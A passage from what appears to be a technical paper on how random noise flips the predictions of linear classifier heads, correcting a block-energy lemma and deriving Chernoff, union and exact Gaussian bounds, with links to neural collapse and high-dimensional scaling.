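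Replacing $\tau$ with $\tau^2$ changes the ratio in the constant to $a = C\tau^2/\sigma^2$ and the condition $a > 1$ to $\tau^2 > \sigma^2/C$. The ratio does not depend on the units, since $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are both squared lengths. The correction weakens the guarantee for margins below 1, because $\tau^2 < \tau$ there, and strengthens it for margins above 1. In the running example, it lowers the energy threshold from 0.632 to 0.4.

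### Noise in the true class's own block

The right-hand side of Theorem 4.3 contains the term $w_y\cdot P_y\delta$, which is the change in the true class's score due to the noise. This term is negative in half of all draws, and in those draws less noise in the rival's block is enough for the rival's score to overtake the true class's. The theorem accounts for this, but the lemma omits the term because it compares the energy in the rival's block with a fixed number.

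The omission matters because a flip does not require the energy $\tau^2$ in the rival's block. In the running example, the shortest flipping perturbation points along $w_k - w_y$ and has length 0.632. Half of its energy of 0.4 raises the score of $k$ and the other half lowers the score of $y$, so the rival's block receives only 0.2. A flip is possible even with no energy in the rival's block. A perturbation of length 0.894 directed against $w_y$ lowers the true class's score to zero, level with all nine rivals, and any further step in that direction puts them ahead. This perturbation is a counterexample to Samanta and colleagues' interpretation of their theorem, which is that an adversary must inject significant energy into the rival's block.

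The simplest repair is to apply Cauchy–Schwarz to the difference $w_k - w_y$ as a whole. That vector lies in the subspace formed by the two blocks together, which has $2K$ dimensions. Let $P_{yk}\delta$ be the noise in this subspace. If class $k$ overtakes class $y$, then

$$\|w_k - w_y\|\,\|P_{yk}\delta\| \;\ge\; (w_k - w_y)\cdot\delta \;\ge\; w_y\cdot h .$$

Dividing by $\|w_k - w_y\|$ leaves the distance to the boundary with class $k$ on the right, and this distance is at least $\tau$, since $\tau$ is the distance to the nearest boundary. Hence

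$$\|P_{yk}\delta\|^2 = \|P_y\delta\|^2 + \|P_k\delta\|^2 \;\ge\; \tau^2 .$$

The energy in the two blocks has mean $2\sigma^2/C$, and $2K/2 = D/C$. The Chernoff bound therefore gives

$$\Pr(k \text{ overtakes } y) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{D}{C}\,(b - 1 - \ln b)\right), \qquad b = \frac{C\tau^2}{2\sigma^2} > 1 .$$

The condition on the margin is now $\tau^2 > 2\sigma^2/C$, twice the value for one block. The Chernoff bound holds for a subspace of any dimension, so going from $K$ to $2K$ needs no new calculation. *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2010) replaces the logarithm in the exponent with a polynomial, which works well for small deviations. At twice the mean, the polynomial would weaken the bound for 100 coordinates by a factor of about a thousand.

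In the running example, the two blocks together have 100 coordinates and receive an energy of $0.2 \pm 0.028$. The threshold of 0.4 is twice the mean, so $b = 2$ and the bound is $e^{-50 \times 0.307}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. The table compares the three versions of the argument for these values.

| Comparison | Smallest margin covered | Bound for one rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy in the rival's block with $\tau$ | 0.10 | $2 \times 10^{-38}$ |
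| Energy in the rival's block with $\tau^2$ | 0.32 | $3 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Energy in both blocks with $\tau^2$ | 0.45 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |

In this example, all three numbers exceed the exact flip probability at a flat boundary, so they are all correct upper bounds here. But only the last one follows from a valid proof.

One can also apply the one-block bound to the rival's block and treat the noise in the true class's block separately. If the weight vectors have equal length, the theorem's threshold without noise in the true class's block is $\sqrt{2}\,\tau = 0.894$. If the energy in the rival's block stays below $\tau^2$, the rival can overtake the true class only when the noise in the true class's block lowers this threshold by at least $0.894 - 0.632 = 0.262$. The relevant component of that noise is normal with standard deviation $s = 0.045$, so the probability of this is about $2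 \times 10^{-9}$. Adding the one-block bound of $3 \times 10^{-18}$ barely changes it. The result is about a hundred times smaller than the two-block bound and requires only $\tau^2 > \sigma^2/C$, but unlike the two-block bound, it depends on the relative lengths of the weight vectors.

### All the rivals together

A linear classifier assigns class $y$ to a region bounded by flat faces, at most one for each rival. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a widely used attack, describes this region as a convex polyhedron and the margin as the distance from the point to its outside. The prediction changes when the noise carries the point across at least one face, so the union bound gives

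$$\Pr(\text{flip}) \;\le\; (C-1)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{D}{C}\,(b - 1 - \ln b)\right).$$

With nine rivals, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, or two flips in a million draws. If some rivals are farther away than $\tau$, using each rival's own distance in the exponent makes the bound smaller.

Combining the two blocks before applying the Chernoff bound gives a tighter result than bounding each block separately. If no block receives more than $\tau^2/2 = 0.2$, then no pair receives more than 0.4 and the prediction does not change. But the bound on the probability that any of the ten blocks exceeds 0.2 is 0.5%, more than two thousand times larger than the bound from pairs. A single block exceeds twice its mean much more often than the sum of two blocks exceeds twice its own mean, because when one block is unusually large, the other is usually near its mean.

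The bound is even smaller for noise of fixed length. If every noise vector has a random direction and a length of exactly 1, the sharper form of the inequality that Dasgupta and Gupta proved for random unit vectors limits the probability for one rival to about $10^{-10}$.

To find a sufficient margin for a given flip probability $p$, one can use the Laurent–Massart inequality for the two-block energy and allow each rival a probability of $p/(C-1)$. The prediction then changes with probability at most $p$ if

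$$\tau^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2}{D}\left[2K + 2\sqrt{2K L} + 2L\right], \qquad L = \ln\frac{C-1}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.001$ in the running example, a margin of 0.60 is enough. With $D = 5{,}000$, ten classes and the same total energy, a margin of 0.49 is enough. As $D$ grows further, the required margin approaches $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/C} = 0.45$, the margin at which the typical energy in two blocks equals $\tau^2$.

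The proof does not cover margins below 0.45 because Cauchy–Schwarz allows for the worst case, in which all the noise in the two blocks points straight at the boundary. Noise can still leave a prediction with a smaller margin unchanged. In the running example, the noise in the two blocks has a typical length of 0.45, but its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.045. The worst case overstates the noise's typical effect by a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$ because the noise is spread over 100 directions.

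### Where the weight vectors of trained networks lie

The second premise, that each weight vector stays inside its own block, is the least justified. Samanta and colleagues argue that components of $w_c$ outside the block of class $c$ do not help distinguish the classes and receive no gradient from the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would then shrink those components to zero.

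This leaves out the pictures of other classes. For a picture of class $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight vector $w_c$ of a rival class $c$ is $p_c h$, where $p_c$ is the probability the network assigns to $c$. Training subtracts a multiple of this gradient from $w_c$. Since $h$ lies in the block of $y$, $w_c$ acquires a negative component there, which helps discrimination by lowering the score of $c$ on pictures of class $y$.

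Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, calculate where this process ends in an idealised model. "Neural collapse" is the tendency of the features of each class to contract to a single point, the class mean, when training continues after the network has fitted all its training examples. The model treats the features as free variables and requires them to be non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative values with zero. It also penalises large features and weights. If $\mu_k$ is the mean feature vector of class $k$ and $n_k$ its number of training examples, the loss is smallest when the class means are mutually perpendicular and

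$$w_k = \alpha\left(C\sqrt{n_k}\,\mu_k - \sum_{m=1}^{C}\sqrt{n_m}\,\mu_m\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the same positive constant for all classes.

If class means are perpendicular and non-negative, no two of them share an active coordinate. Their dot product is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. An ordinary ReLU network in this ideal state therefore has a block structure even without the CCAR penalty, although the blocks may differ in size.

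The weight vectors, by contrast, extend over all the blocks. With ten equally frequent classes, 10% of the squared length of $w_k$ lies outside the block of class $k$. The one-block argument breaks down, because $w_k \cdot \delta$ now depends on noise in every block. But the sum in the formula is the same for all classes and cancels when one weight vector is subtracted from another:

$$w_k - w_y = \alpha C\left(\sqrt{n_k}\,\mu_k - \sqrt{n_y}\,\mu_y\right).$$

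A component that all weight vectors share changes every score by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. The difference between the weight vectors of $k$ and $y$ still lies in the blocks of $k$ and $y$, so the two-block bound holds unchanged.

To test the formula, Dang and colleagues trained a six-layer perceptron and two convolutional image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, on subsets of standard image datasets; the classes in these subsets had unequal sizes. The normalised distance between the learned and predicted weights fell to small values during training. This supports the formula for the class means of the training data, but the features of new images can scatter around those means.

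*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves a similar result without treating the features as free variables. The network has one hidden ReLU layer and is trained from very small initial weights by an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof requires any two inputs of the same class to have a positive dot product and any two inputs of different classes to have a negative one, a strong assumption that simple real data meet only approximately. The class means again become perpendicular, and the difference between two classes' weight vectors again involves only the directions of those two classes.

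In this result, the features of a class line up along one direction but keep different lengths, so they do not contract to a point. If the classifier weights all class directions equally, a feature vector of length $\rho$ has a margin of $\rho/\sqrt{2}$, so pictures with shorter feature vectors lie closer to the boundary. With the noise of the running example, the two-block bound covers only feature vectors longer than 0.632.

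Rare classes are at a disadvantage for a related reason. From the formula for $w_k - w_y$, the distance from the mean of class $y$ to the boundary with class $k$ is

$$\tau_k = \frac{\sqrt{n_y}\,\|\mu_y\|^2}{\sqrt{n_k\|\mu_k\|^2 + n_y\|\mu_y\|^2}} .$$

With equal class sizes, this distance is again $\|\mu_y\|/\sqrt{2}$. Now suppose class $k$ has so many more examples that $\sqrt{n_k}\,\|\mu_k\|$ is twice $\sqrt{n_y}\,\|\mu_y\|$, while $\|\mu_y\|$ is still 0.894. The squared distance falls from 0.4 to 0.16, which is below the mean energy of 0.2 in the two blocks, so the bound no longer gives any guarantee. If a class has fewer examples than a threshold that depends on the two penalties, its mean shrinks to zero. All classes below the threshold share the same weight vector, so there is no margin between them.

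Class means are not always perpendicular. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, analyse a model with free features and squared-error loss. In this model, when classes are equally frequent, a strong penalty on the classifier's offsets makes the class means perpendicular. A weak penalty makes them form a simplex, in which the angle between every pair is the same and as wide as possible. For ten classes this angle is about 96 degrees, so the class means cannot lie in separate blocks.

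### What the blocks contribute to the bound

The two-block proof still works when the class means are not perpendicular, because the premise that $h$ lies in its own block only simplifies the formula for $\tau$. If $h$ also has a component in a rival's block, the rival's clean score is no longer zero, and the noise has to close the gap $w_y\cdot h - w_k \cdot h$ instead of $w_y \cdot h$. Dividing this gap by $\|w_k - w_y\|$ still gives the distance to the boundary, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. Offsets in the scores also change the gap but not the rest of the proof.

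The premise about the weights is also stronger than necessary. The proof needs only a $2K$-dimensional subspace that contains $w_k - w_y$ and does not depend on the noise. Every linear classifier has such a subspace, since any fixed vector lies in a subspace of every dimension from 1 to $D$. By rotation invariance, the noise energy in this subspace has the same distribution as the energy in two blocks. The corrected bound therefore holds for any last linear layer with margin $\tau$, however it was trained. The lemma cannot explain why a network trained with CCAR should tolerate feature noise better than an ordinary network with the same margin. CCAR can improve the bound only by increasing the margin relative to the noise.

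The argument also works without a fixed number of classes. Fixing the number lets us write the exponent as $D$ times a constant, but at a given margin the bound becomes stronger as classes are added. With $D = 500$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.4$ as before, but 100 classes, each block has five coordinates. The mean energy in two blocks falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the bound for one rival falls from $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-35}$. The union bound over all 99 rivals is about $2 \times 10^{-33}$.

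The noise and the boundary to that rival are the same in both cases. Only the subspace in the proof changes, shrinking from 100 dimensions to 10, and the smaller subspace contains less noise that does not affect the two scores. We can shrink it further, to the single line along $w_k - w_y$. On that line the noise is one normal variable with standard deviation $s$, so we can calculate the probability of crossing the boundary exactly.

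## The flip probability at a flat boundary

Let $x$ be a point of predicted class $y$ at distance $\tau_k$ from the flat boundary with a rival class $k$. Let $u_k$ be the boundary's unit normal, pointing from $x$ toward the boundary. For a linear classifier, $u_k = (w_k - w_y)/\|w_k - w_y\|$. If we rotate the coordinate system so that its first axis points along $u_k$, the boundary fixes only the first coordinate, and the other $D - 1$ coordinates can take any value. The noise $\delta$ moves $x$ across the boundary exactly when $u_k\cdot\delta \ge \tau_k$.

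The component $u_k\cdot\delta$ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s = \sigma/\sqrt{D}$. Therefore

$$\Pr(k \text{ overtakes } y) = Q\!\left(\frac{\tau_k}{s}\right) = Q\!\left(\frac{\tau_k\sqrt{D}}{\sigma}\right), \qquad Q(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_t^\infty e^{-v^2/2}\,dv .$$

Here $Q$ without an index is the upper tail of the standard normal distribution (the chi-square variable $Q_K$ is unrelated). With only two classes, $\tau_k$ is the margin $\tau$ and $Q(\tau/s)$ is the flip probability. The formula is exact in every dimension, and its derivation uses no concentration inequality. It depends on the dimension only through $s = \sigma/\sqrt{D}$.

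Shifting the variable of integration by $t$ gives a simple bound for $t \ge 0$:

$$Q(t) = e^{-t^2/2}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_0^\infty e^{-tv}\,e^{-v^2/2}\,dv \;\le\; \tfrac12\, e^{-t^2/2},$$

because $e^{-tv} \le 1$ and half of the normal distribution lies above zero. So for two classes

$$\Pr(\text{flip}) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \exp\!\left(-\frac{D\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the same bound without the factor $\tfrac12$. For large $t$, $Q(t)$ is close to $e^{-t^2/2}/(t\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the bound has the right exponent and is too large only by a factor roughly proportional to $t$.

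If the margin equals $s$, the noise flips the prediction in 16% of draws. At $3s$ it does so in 0.13% of draws, and at $5s$ in about 3 in 10 million. For the ImageNet-size picture with $s = 0.1$ and a single flat boundary at distance 1, the margin is $10s$, so the flip probability is $Q(10)$, or about $8 \times 10^{-24}$.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

For other noise with independent coordinates, $u_k\cdot\delta$ is a weighted sum of $D$ independent terms. By the central limit theorem, this sum is approximately normal if no single term dominates. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) uses this argument to extend its Gaussian formula to other noise in high dimensions when Lyapunov's condition holds.

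The approximation fails when the boundary depends on very few coordinates. Franceschi and colleagues consider a classifier that uses only the first coordinate, under noise drawn uniformly from a cube. The problem is then one-dimensional however large $D$ is. The noise in that coordinate is uniform, so it can never cross a boundary beyond its largest possible value. Even for a well-spread normal vector, the central limit theorem limits only the absolute error of the probability, not the relative error. The approximation is therefore accurate enough to support an estimate such as "about 2%", but not a value such as $10^{-24}$.

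### More than two classes

With $C$ classes there are $C - 1$ normals, and the prediction flips if the noise crosses at least one boundary. The flip probability is at least that of crossing the nearest boundary and at most the sum over all of them:

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\tau}{s}\right) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{flip}) \;\le\; \sum_{k\ne y} Q\!\left(\frac{\tau_k}{s}\right) \;\le\; (C-1)\,Q\!\left(\frac{\tau}{s}\right) \;\le\; \tfrac12\exp\!\left(\ln(C-1) - \frac{D\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

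The number of classes matters when $\ln(C-1)$ is comparable to $D\tau^2/2\sigma^2 = \tau^2/2s^2$. In the running example with $\tau^2 = 0.4$, these are 2.2 and 100, so the eight additional classes are irrelevant. Extra classes matter more when the margin is only a few times $s$. A flip probability of at most 0.001 is guaranteed, by the union bound, with a margin of $3.1s$ for two classes, $3.7s$ for ten and $4.8s$ for 1,000.

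Only classes whose boundaries are almost as close as the nearest one contribute noticeably to the flip probability. If the nearest boundary is $5s$ away, the flip probability is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and another boundary at $7.5s$ adds only about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. A classifier with 1,000 labels may therefore have only a handful of relevant competing classes for a given image.

The union bound counts a noise draw once for each boundary it crosses. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* avoids this double counting by using the dot products between the unit normals, which are the correlations between the noise components along those normals. Together with the distances $\tau_k$, these correlations determine the flip probability of a linear classifier exactly. If all normals are perpendicular to each other, the components are independent and the probability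 is $1 - \prod_{k\ne y}\left(1 - Q(\tau_k/s)\right)$.

In the running example, the weight vectors are perpendicular, but the angle between any two normals is 60 degrees. Each normal is $(w_k - w_y)/\sqrt2$, so any two share the term $-w_y$ and have dot product $\tfrac12$. Noise that lowers the true class's score moves the point towards all nine boundaries at once.

This overlap matters little when flips are rare. If all nine boundaries are $5s$ away, the union bound is only about 1% too large. If they are all $s$ away, the union bound is 1.43, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The formula for perpendicular normals gives 0.79, but the true flip probability is 0.52.

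The logarithm is needed even without the union bound. Suppose 999 perpendicular boundaries all lie at distance $3.2s$. Each alone flips the prediction in 0.07% of draws, but together they flip it in about half.

### How much the energy condition gives away

The two-block bound used the fact that a flip requires noise energy of at least $\tau^2$ in the blocks of the true class and the rival. For $\tau^2 = 0.4$ this gave a probability of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for one rival. The exact value is

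$$Q\!\left(\sqrt{0.4 \times 500}\right) = Q(14.1) \approx 10^{-45}.$$

The difference has a simple form. For any fixed subspace of dimension $m$ that contains the normal, let $a = D\tau^2/(m\sigma^2)$ be the ratio of $\tau^2$ to the mean noise energy in the subspace. If $a > 1$, the exponent in the Chernoff bound is

$$\frac{m}{2}\,(a - 1 - \ln a) \;=\; \frac{D\tau^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{m}{2}\,(1 + \ln a).$$

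The first term on the right is the exponent for a single direction. The second weakens the bound because it counts noise energy in $m$ directions when only one affects the comparison. In the running example, the first term is 100 and, for $m = 100$, the second is about 85. With $m = 1$, the bound improves to $9 \times 10^{-43}$, which is still larger than the exact value because the Chernoff bound is not tight and the energy also includes noise pointing away from the boundary.

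For smaller margins, the energy condition cannot explain why flips are rare. When $\tau^2 = 0.05$, the mean noise energy in the two blocks is 0.2, and by the lower-tail Chernoff bound the energy falls below 0.05 with probability less than $2 \times 10^{-14}$. Practically every draw therefore has enough energy in the two blocks to reach the boundary. Yet the rival overtakes the true class with probability $Q(5)$, or about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and the probability that any of the nine rivals does so is at most $3 \times 10^{-6}$.

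In high dimensions, the noise is usually long enough to cross the boundary but rarely points in the right direction. Its typical length in the two blocks is 0.45, about twice the margin of 0.22, so it must point within about 60 degrees of the normal to cross. A third of directions in the plane meet this condition, but only about 5 in 100 million do in 100 dimensions. The actual flip probability is somewhat higher because the noise varies in length, and a longer vector can cross at a wider angle.

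For a linear decision, the energy condition is thus sufficient for rare flips but not necessary. In the running example, a proof that relies on it would require $\tau^2 > 0.2$, but flips are already rare enough for most purposes at $\tau^2 = 0.05$.

### Noise drawn uniformly from a ball

Sutton and colleagues, whose tests on trained image networks also found large random perturbations mostly harmless, analyse a different kind of noise. They draw the perturbed point uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Their Theorem 1 states that for a flat boundary at distance $\tau \le r$

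$$\Pr(\text{flip}) \;\le\; \frac12\left(1 - \frac{\tau^2}{r^2}\right)^{D/2}.$$

The proof compares volumes. The points of the ball beyond the boundary form a cap. Let $c$ be the boundary point nearest to $x$, and let $u$ be the unit vector from $x$ to $c$. Every point $z$ in the cap satisfies $u\cdot(z - x) \ge \tau$, and therefore

$$\|z - c\|^2 = \|z - x\|^2 - 2\tau\,u\cdot(z-x) + \tau^2 \;\le\; r^2 - \tau^2 .$$

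So the cap fits into half of a smaller ball with centre $c$ and radius $\sqrt{r^2 - \tau^2}$. The volume of a ball is proportional to the $D$-th power of its radius, so dividing the volume of the half-ball by that of the original ball gives the theorem.

To compare this with Gaussian noise, note that most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. For $D = 500$, half of it lies in an outer shell with a thickness of 0.14% of the radius. The radius $r$ therefore plays the role of the typical length $\sigma$. Setting $r = \sigma$ and using $1 - q \le e^{-q}$ with $q = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ gives

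$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{D/2} \;\le\; \frac12\exp\!\left(-\frac{D\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is the Gaussian bound. If instead $r = s\sqrt{D}$ and $D$ grows while $s$ and $\tau$ stay fixed, the left side tends to $\tfrac12 e^{-\tau^2/2s^2}$. Sutton and colleagues note that Gaussian noise with fixed variance per coordinate, like uniform noise from a cube, behaves much like noise from a ball whose radius grows with $\sqrt{D}$. Their exponential decrease with dimension holds for a fixed radius $r$.

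The exact probability for the ball also approaches the Gaussian one. It is

$$\Pr(\text{flip}) = \frac{\displaystyle\int_{\tau/r}^{1} (1 - t^2)^{(D-1)/2}\,dt}{\displaystyle 2\int_{0}^{1} (1 - t^2)^{(D-1)/2}\,dt}.$$

Substituting $t = v/\sqrt{D-1}$ turns the integrand into $(1 - v^2/(D-1))^{(D-1)/2}$, which tends to $e^{-v^2/2}$ as $D$ grows. In an appendix, Sutton and colleagues omit the factor 2 in the denominator, so they divide the cap's volume by half the ball's volume and get twice the correct probability. The omission does not affect Theorem 1.

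In the running example with $\tau^2 = 0.05$ and $r = \sigma = 1$, the exact probabilities are $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ for the ball and $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ for Gaussian noise. The upper bounds are $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$.

The agreement breaks down when the margin is a sizeable fraction of the noise length. For $\tau^2 = 0.4$, Theorem 1 gives $2 \times 10^{-56}$, whereas the exact Gaussian value is $10^{-45}$. Crossing the boundary requires noise with an energy of at least 0.4 along the normal. Gaussian noise can reach this through one very large component while the other 499 keep their usual total energy of about 1. In a ball of radius 1, the total energy cannot exceed 1, so the other components must also shrink to a combined energy of at most 0.6, which is extremely unlikely. When $\tau$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the exponents of the two bounds differ by about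 $D\tau^4/4\sigma^4$. The bounds agree well if this difference is much smaller than 1. It is 0.3 for $\tau^2 = 0.05$ and 20 for $\tau^2 = 0.4$.

### Decision rules that respond to energy

The energy in a class block does determine the outcome for some classifiers. To see which ones, we keep the blocks of the running example and a clean feature vector $h$ of length $\rho$ in the block of class $y$, but replace the linear head with other rules.

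A nearest-subspace rule predicts the class whose block contains the most energy. The name fits because the squared distance from a feature vector $v$ to the subspace of class $k$ is $\|v\|^2 - \|P_k v\|^2$, which is smallest where the projected energy is largest. The cheapest way to flip this rule is to shorten $h$ by $\rho/2$ and add a vector of length $\rho/2$ in a rival's block. The margin is therefore $\tau = \rho/\sqrt2$, the same as for the linear head with equally long, perpendicular weight vectors. Under noise, class $k$ overtakes class $y$ when

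$$\|P_k\delta\|^2 - \|P_y\delta\|^2 \;\ge\; \rho^2 + 2\,h\cdot\delta .$$

On average, the noise adds the same energy, $\sigma^2/C = 0.1$, to each block. These means cancel, so the difference between the two noise energies has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.028. The signal only has to exceed the fluctuations of this difference and the normal term $2\,h\cdot\delta$.

An exact formula exists for even $K$. Half of a chi-square variable with $K$ degrees of freedom has the same distribution as the waiting time for the $K/2$-th event in a stream of random events that arrive at an average rate of 1. The signal $h$ adds a random number of further events for the true class to wait for, and this number has a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of independent rare events) with mean $\rho^2/2s^2$. Comparing the two energies thus becomes a race between two streams in which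 each new event is equally likely to belong to either. Counting the rival's events gives

$$\Pr(k \text{ overtakes } y) = \Pr\!\left(B + N \le \tfrac{K}{2} - 1\right),$$

where $B$ is the number of heads in $K - 1$ fair coin tosses and $N$ is an independent Poisson variable with mean $\tau^2/2s^2$. For $K = 50$, $B$ has mean 24.5 and standard deviation 3.5. When $\tau^2 = 0.05$, $N$ has mean 12.5, so $B + N$ is usually well above 24 and the rival wins in only 0.4% of draws.

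Now consider a rule that changes its answer from $y$ to $k$ as soon as the energy in the block of $k$ reaches a fixed level, whatever the other blocks contain. A monitor that rejects an input when a supposedly inactive block becomes active would work in the same way. The clean energy in that block is zero, so the shortest perturbation that triggers the rule has a length equal to the square root of the level. The level is therefore $\tau^2$, and a flip occurs exactly when

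$$\|P_k\delta\|^2 \ge \tau^2 .$$

This is the event in the lemma of Samanta and colleagues, with $\tau$ replaced by $\tau^2$. For this rule, the energy condition is the correct one, and noise in the true class's block has no effect.

The table compares the probability that a given rival wins under each rule at the same margin, with $D = 500$, $K = 50$ and $\sigma = 1$.

| $\tau^2$ | Linear head | Nearest subspace | Fixed energy level |
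| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | $10^{-45}$ | $10^{-30}$ | $8 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| 0.2 | $8 \times 10^{-24}$ | $2 \times 10^{-13}$ | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.1 | $8 \times 10^{-13}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.004 | 0.999 |

Only the last column has a sharp threshold at the mean energy of 0.1. Almost every draw triggers the rule when the level is half the mean, and almost none does when it is twice the mean. The transition becomes sharper as $D$ grows with $C$ and $\sigma$ fixed, because the block energy varies less from draw to draw.

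The rules differ in how many directions lead to a flip at distance $\tau$. The linear head has one such direction for each rival, so the noise must have a large enough component along that direction. Under the fixed-level rule, the boundary curves around the point and lies at distance $\tau$ along any of the 50 directions in the rival's block, so small components along these directions add up to a flip. Samanta and colleagues analyse a linear head, so the first column applies, and their energy threshold greatly overstates the margin their classifier needs.

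## How margin and noise must scale with dimension

At a flat boundary, a rival class at distance $\tau$ outscores the true class with probability $Q(\tau\sqrt{D}/\sigma)$. Extra dimensions therefore make flips rarer if $\tau$ and $\sigma$ stay fixed, but both can change with $D$. For example, a larger picture usually receives a longer noise vector, and its classifier may have a different margin. The claim that high dimension protects a classifier is incomplete unless it specifies how $\tau$ and $\sigma$ depend on $D$.

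### What stays fixed as the dimension grows

In the running example ($D = 500$, $C = 10$, $\sigma = 1$, so $s = 0.045$), a rival at a margin of 0.1 wins in 1.3% of draws. We now increase $D$ to 5,000.

If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ stay the same, the component of the noise towards the boundary shrinks to 0.014, and the probability falls to $8 \times 10^{-13}$. This is the setting of the lemma by Samanta and colleagues. If $s$ and $\tau$ stay the same instead, the noise vector becomes 3.2 times as long, but the probability remains 1.3% because all the additional noise is parallel to the boundary. The probability also remains 1.3% if $\sigma$ stays the same and the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$, here to 0.032.

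The table compares these cases with the energy condition $\tau^2 > 2\sigma^2/C$, which the two-block proof requires. Since $C = D/K$, this is equivalent to $\tau^2 > 2Ks^2$. How the condition scales with $D$ depends on whether the number of classes $C$ or the block size $K$ stays fixed.

| Fixed as $D$ grows | Exact probability for one rival | Energy condition, $C$ fixed | Energy condition, $K$ fixed |
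| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\sigma$ and $\tau$ | vanishes exponentially in $D$ | does not depend on $D$ | holds once $D$ is large enough |
| $s$ and $\tau$ | constant, $Q(\tau/s)$ | fails once $D \ge C\tau^2/2s^2$ | does not depend on $D$ |
| $\sigma$ and $\tau\sqrt{D}$ | constant, $Q(\tau\sqrt{D}/\sigma)$ | fails once $D \ge C(\tau\sqrt{D})^2/2\sigma^2$ | does not depend on $D$ |
| $s$ and $\tau/\sqrt{D}$ | vanishes exponentially in $D$ | does not depend on $D$ | holds once $D$ is large enough |

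The first and last rows describe the same case in different units, because multiplying every length by $\sqrt{D}$ turns one into the other. The same is true of the second and third rows. The flip probability depends only on the ratio $\tau/\sigma$ and the dimension $D$. If the ratio is constant, the probability falls to zero exponentially in $D$. If the ratio shrinks like $D^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$, the probability still goes to zero, but the exponent grows only like $D^{1-2\gamma}$. At $\gamma = \tfrac12$ the probability is constant, and for larger $\gamma$ it rises towards one half.

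With $C$ fixed, the energy condition can fail merely because $D$ grows. For $\tau^2 = 0.4$ and $s = 0.045$, the exact probability for one rival stays at $10^{-45}$. But the two blocks gain coordinates, and at $D = 1{,}000$ their mean noise energy reaches 0.4, so the proof no longer applies. With $K$ fixed, the proof uses the same number of directions as $D$ grows, and the energy condition follows the exact probability much more closely.

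### More classes as well as more dimensions

Adding classes also adds decision boundaries. The union bound over all rival classes has exponent $\ln(C-1) - D\tau^2/2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are fixed and the network gains one class for every $K$ new coordinates, the first term grows like $\ln D$ and the second like $D$, so the probability of a flip still falls exponentially with $D$. This probability goes to zero even if the number of classes grows exponentially with $D$, as long as the growth rate is below $\tau^2/2\sigma^2$.

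At fixed $s$ and $\tau$, the second term is constant and the additional boundaries eventually matter. If all boundaries lie at distance $5s$ and their normals are perpendicular, the flip probability is 0.03% with 1,000 classes and 25% with a million. It tends to 1 as $C$ grows, unless the margin also grows, to roughly $s\sqrt{2\ln C}$. For perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, as in the running example, a margin of about $s\sqrt{\ln C}$ is enough, because the boundary normals share a component in the direction that lowers the true class's score. Going from a thousand classes to a million multiplies both thresholds by only 1.4.

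Sutton and colleagues similarly extend their two-class results, one boundary at a time, to regions where the number of classes that meet is small relative to the dimension. They leave open the case where many classes meet, but expect such regions to have so little volume that data rarely fall into them.

### Two overlapping balls

So far we have taken the margin as given, but Sutton and colleagues also model the data, so the margin follows from where the points lie. In their first model, the two classes occupy balls of radius 1 in $D$ dimensions. The centres lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at distance $g$ from it, so the balls overlap when $g < 1$. The distribution within each ball may be uneven, but its density is at most $A$ times the uniform density. The classifier labels each point by the side of the boundary it lies on.

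They prove three things about a randomly drawn point:

- The classifier labels it correctly with probability at least $1 - \tfrac12 A(1-g^2)^{D/2}$ (Theorem 4).
- For any length $\ell$ between $g$ and $1+g$, some perturbation no longer than $\ell$ makes the classifier wrong, with probability at least $1 - \tfrac12 A\,(1-(\ell-g)^2)^{D/2}$ (Theorem 5).
- Noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r > g$ makes the classifier wrong with probability at most $A\,\bigl(1 - g^2/(1+r)^2\bigr)^{D/2}$ (Theorem 6).

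For fixed $g$, $\ell > g$ and $r$, the probabilities that the classifier is accurate, that it is vulnerable to short, deliberately chosen perturbations, and that it is stable under random noise each approach 1 exponentially fast as the dimension grows.

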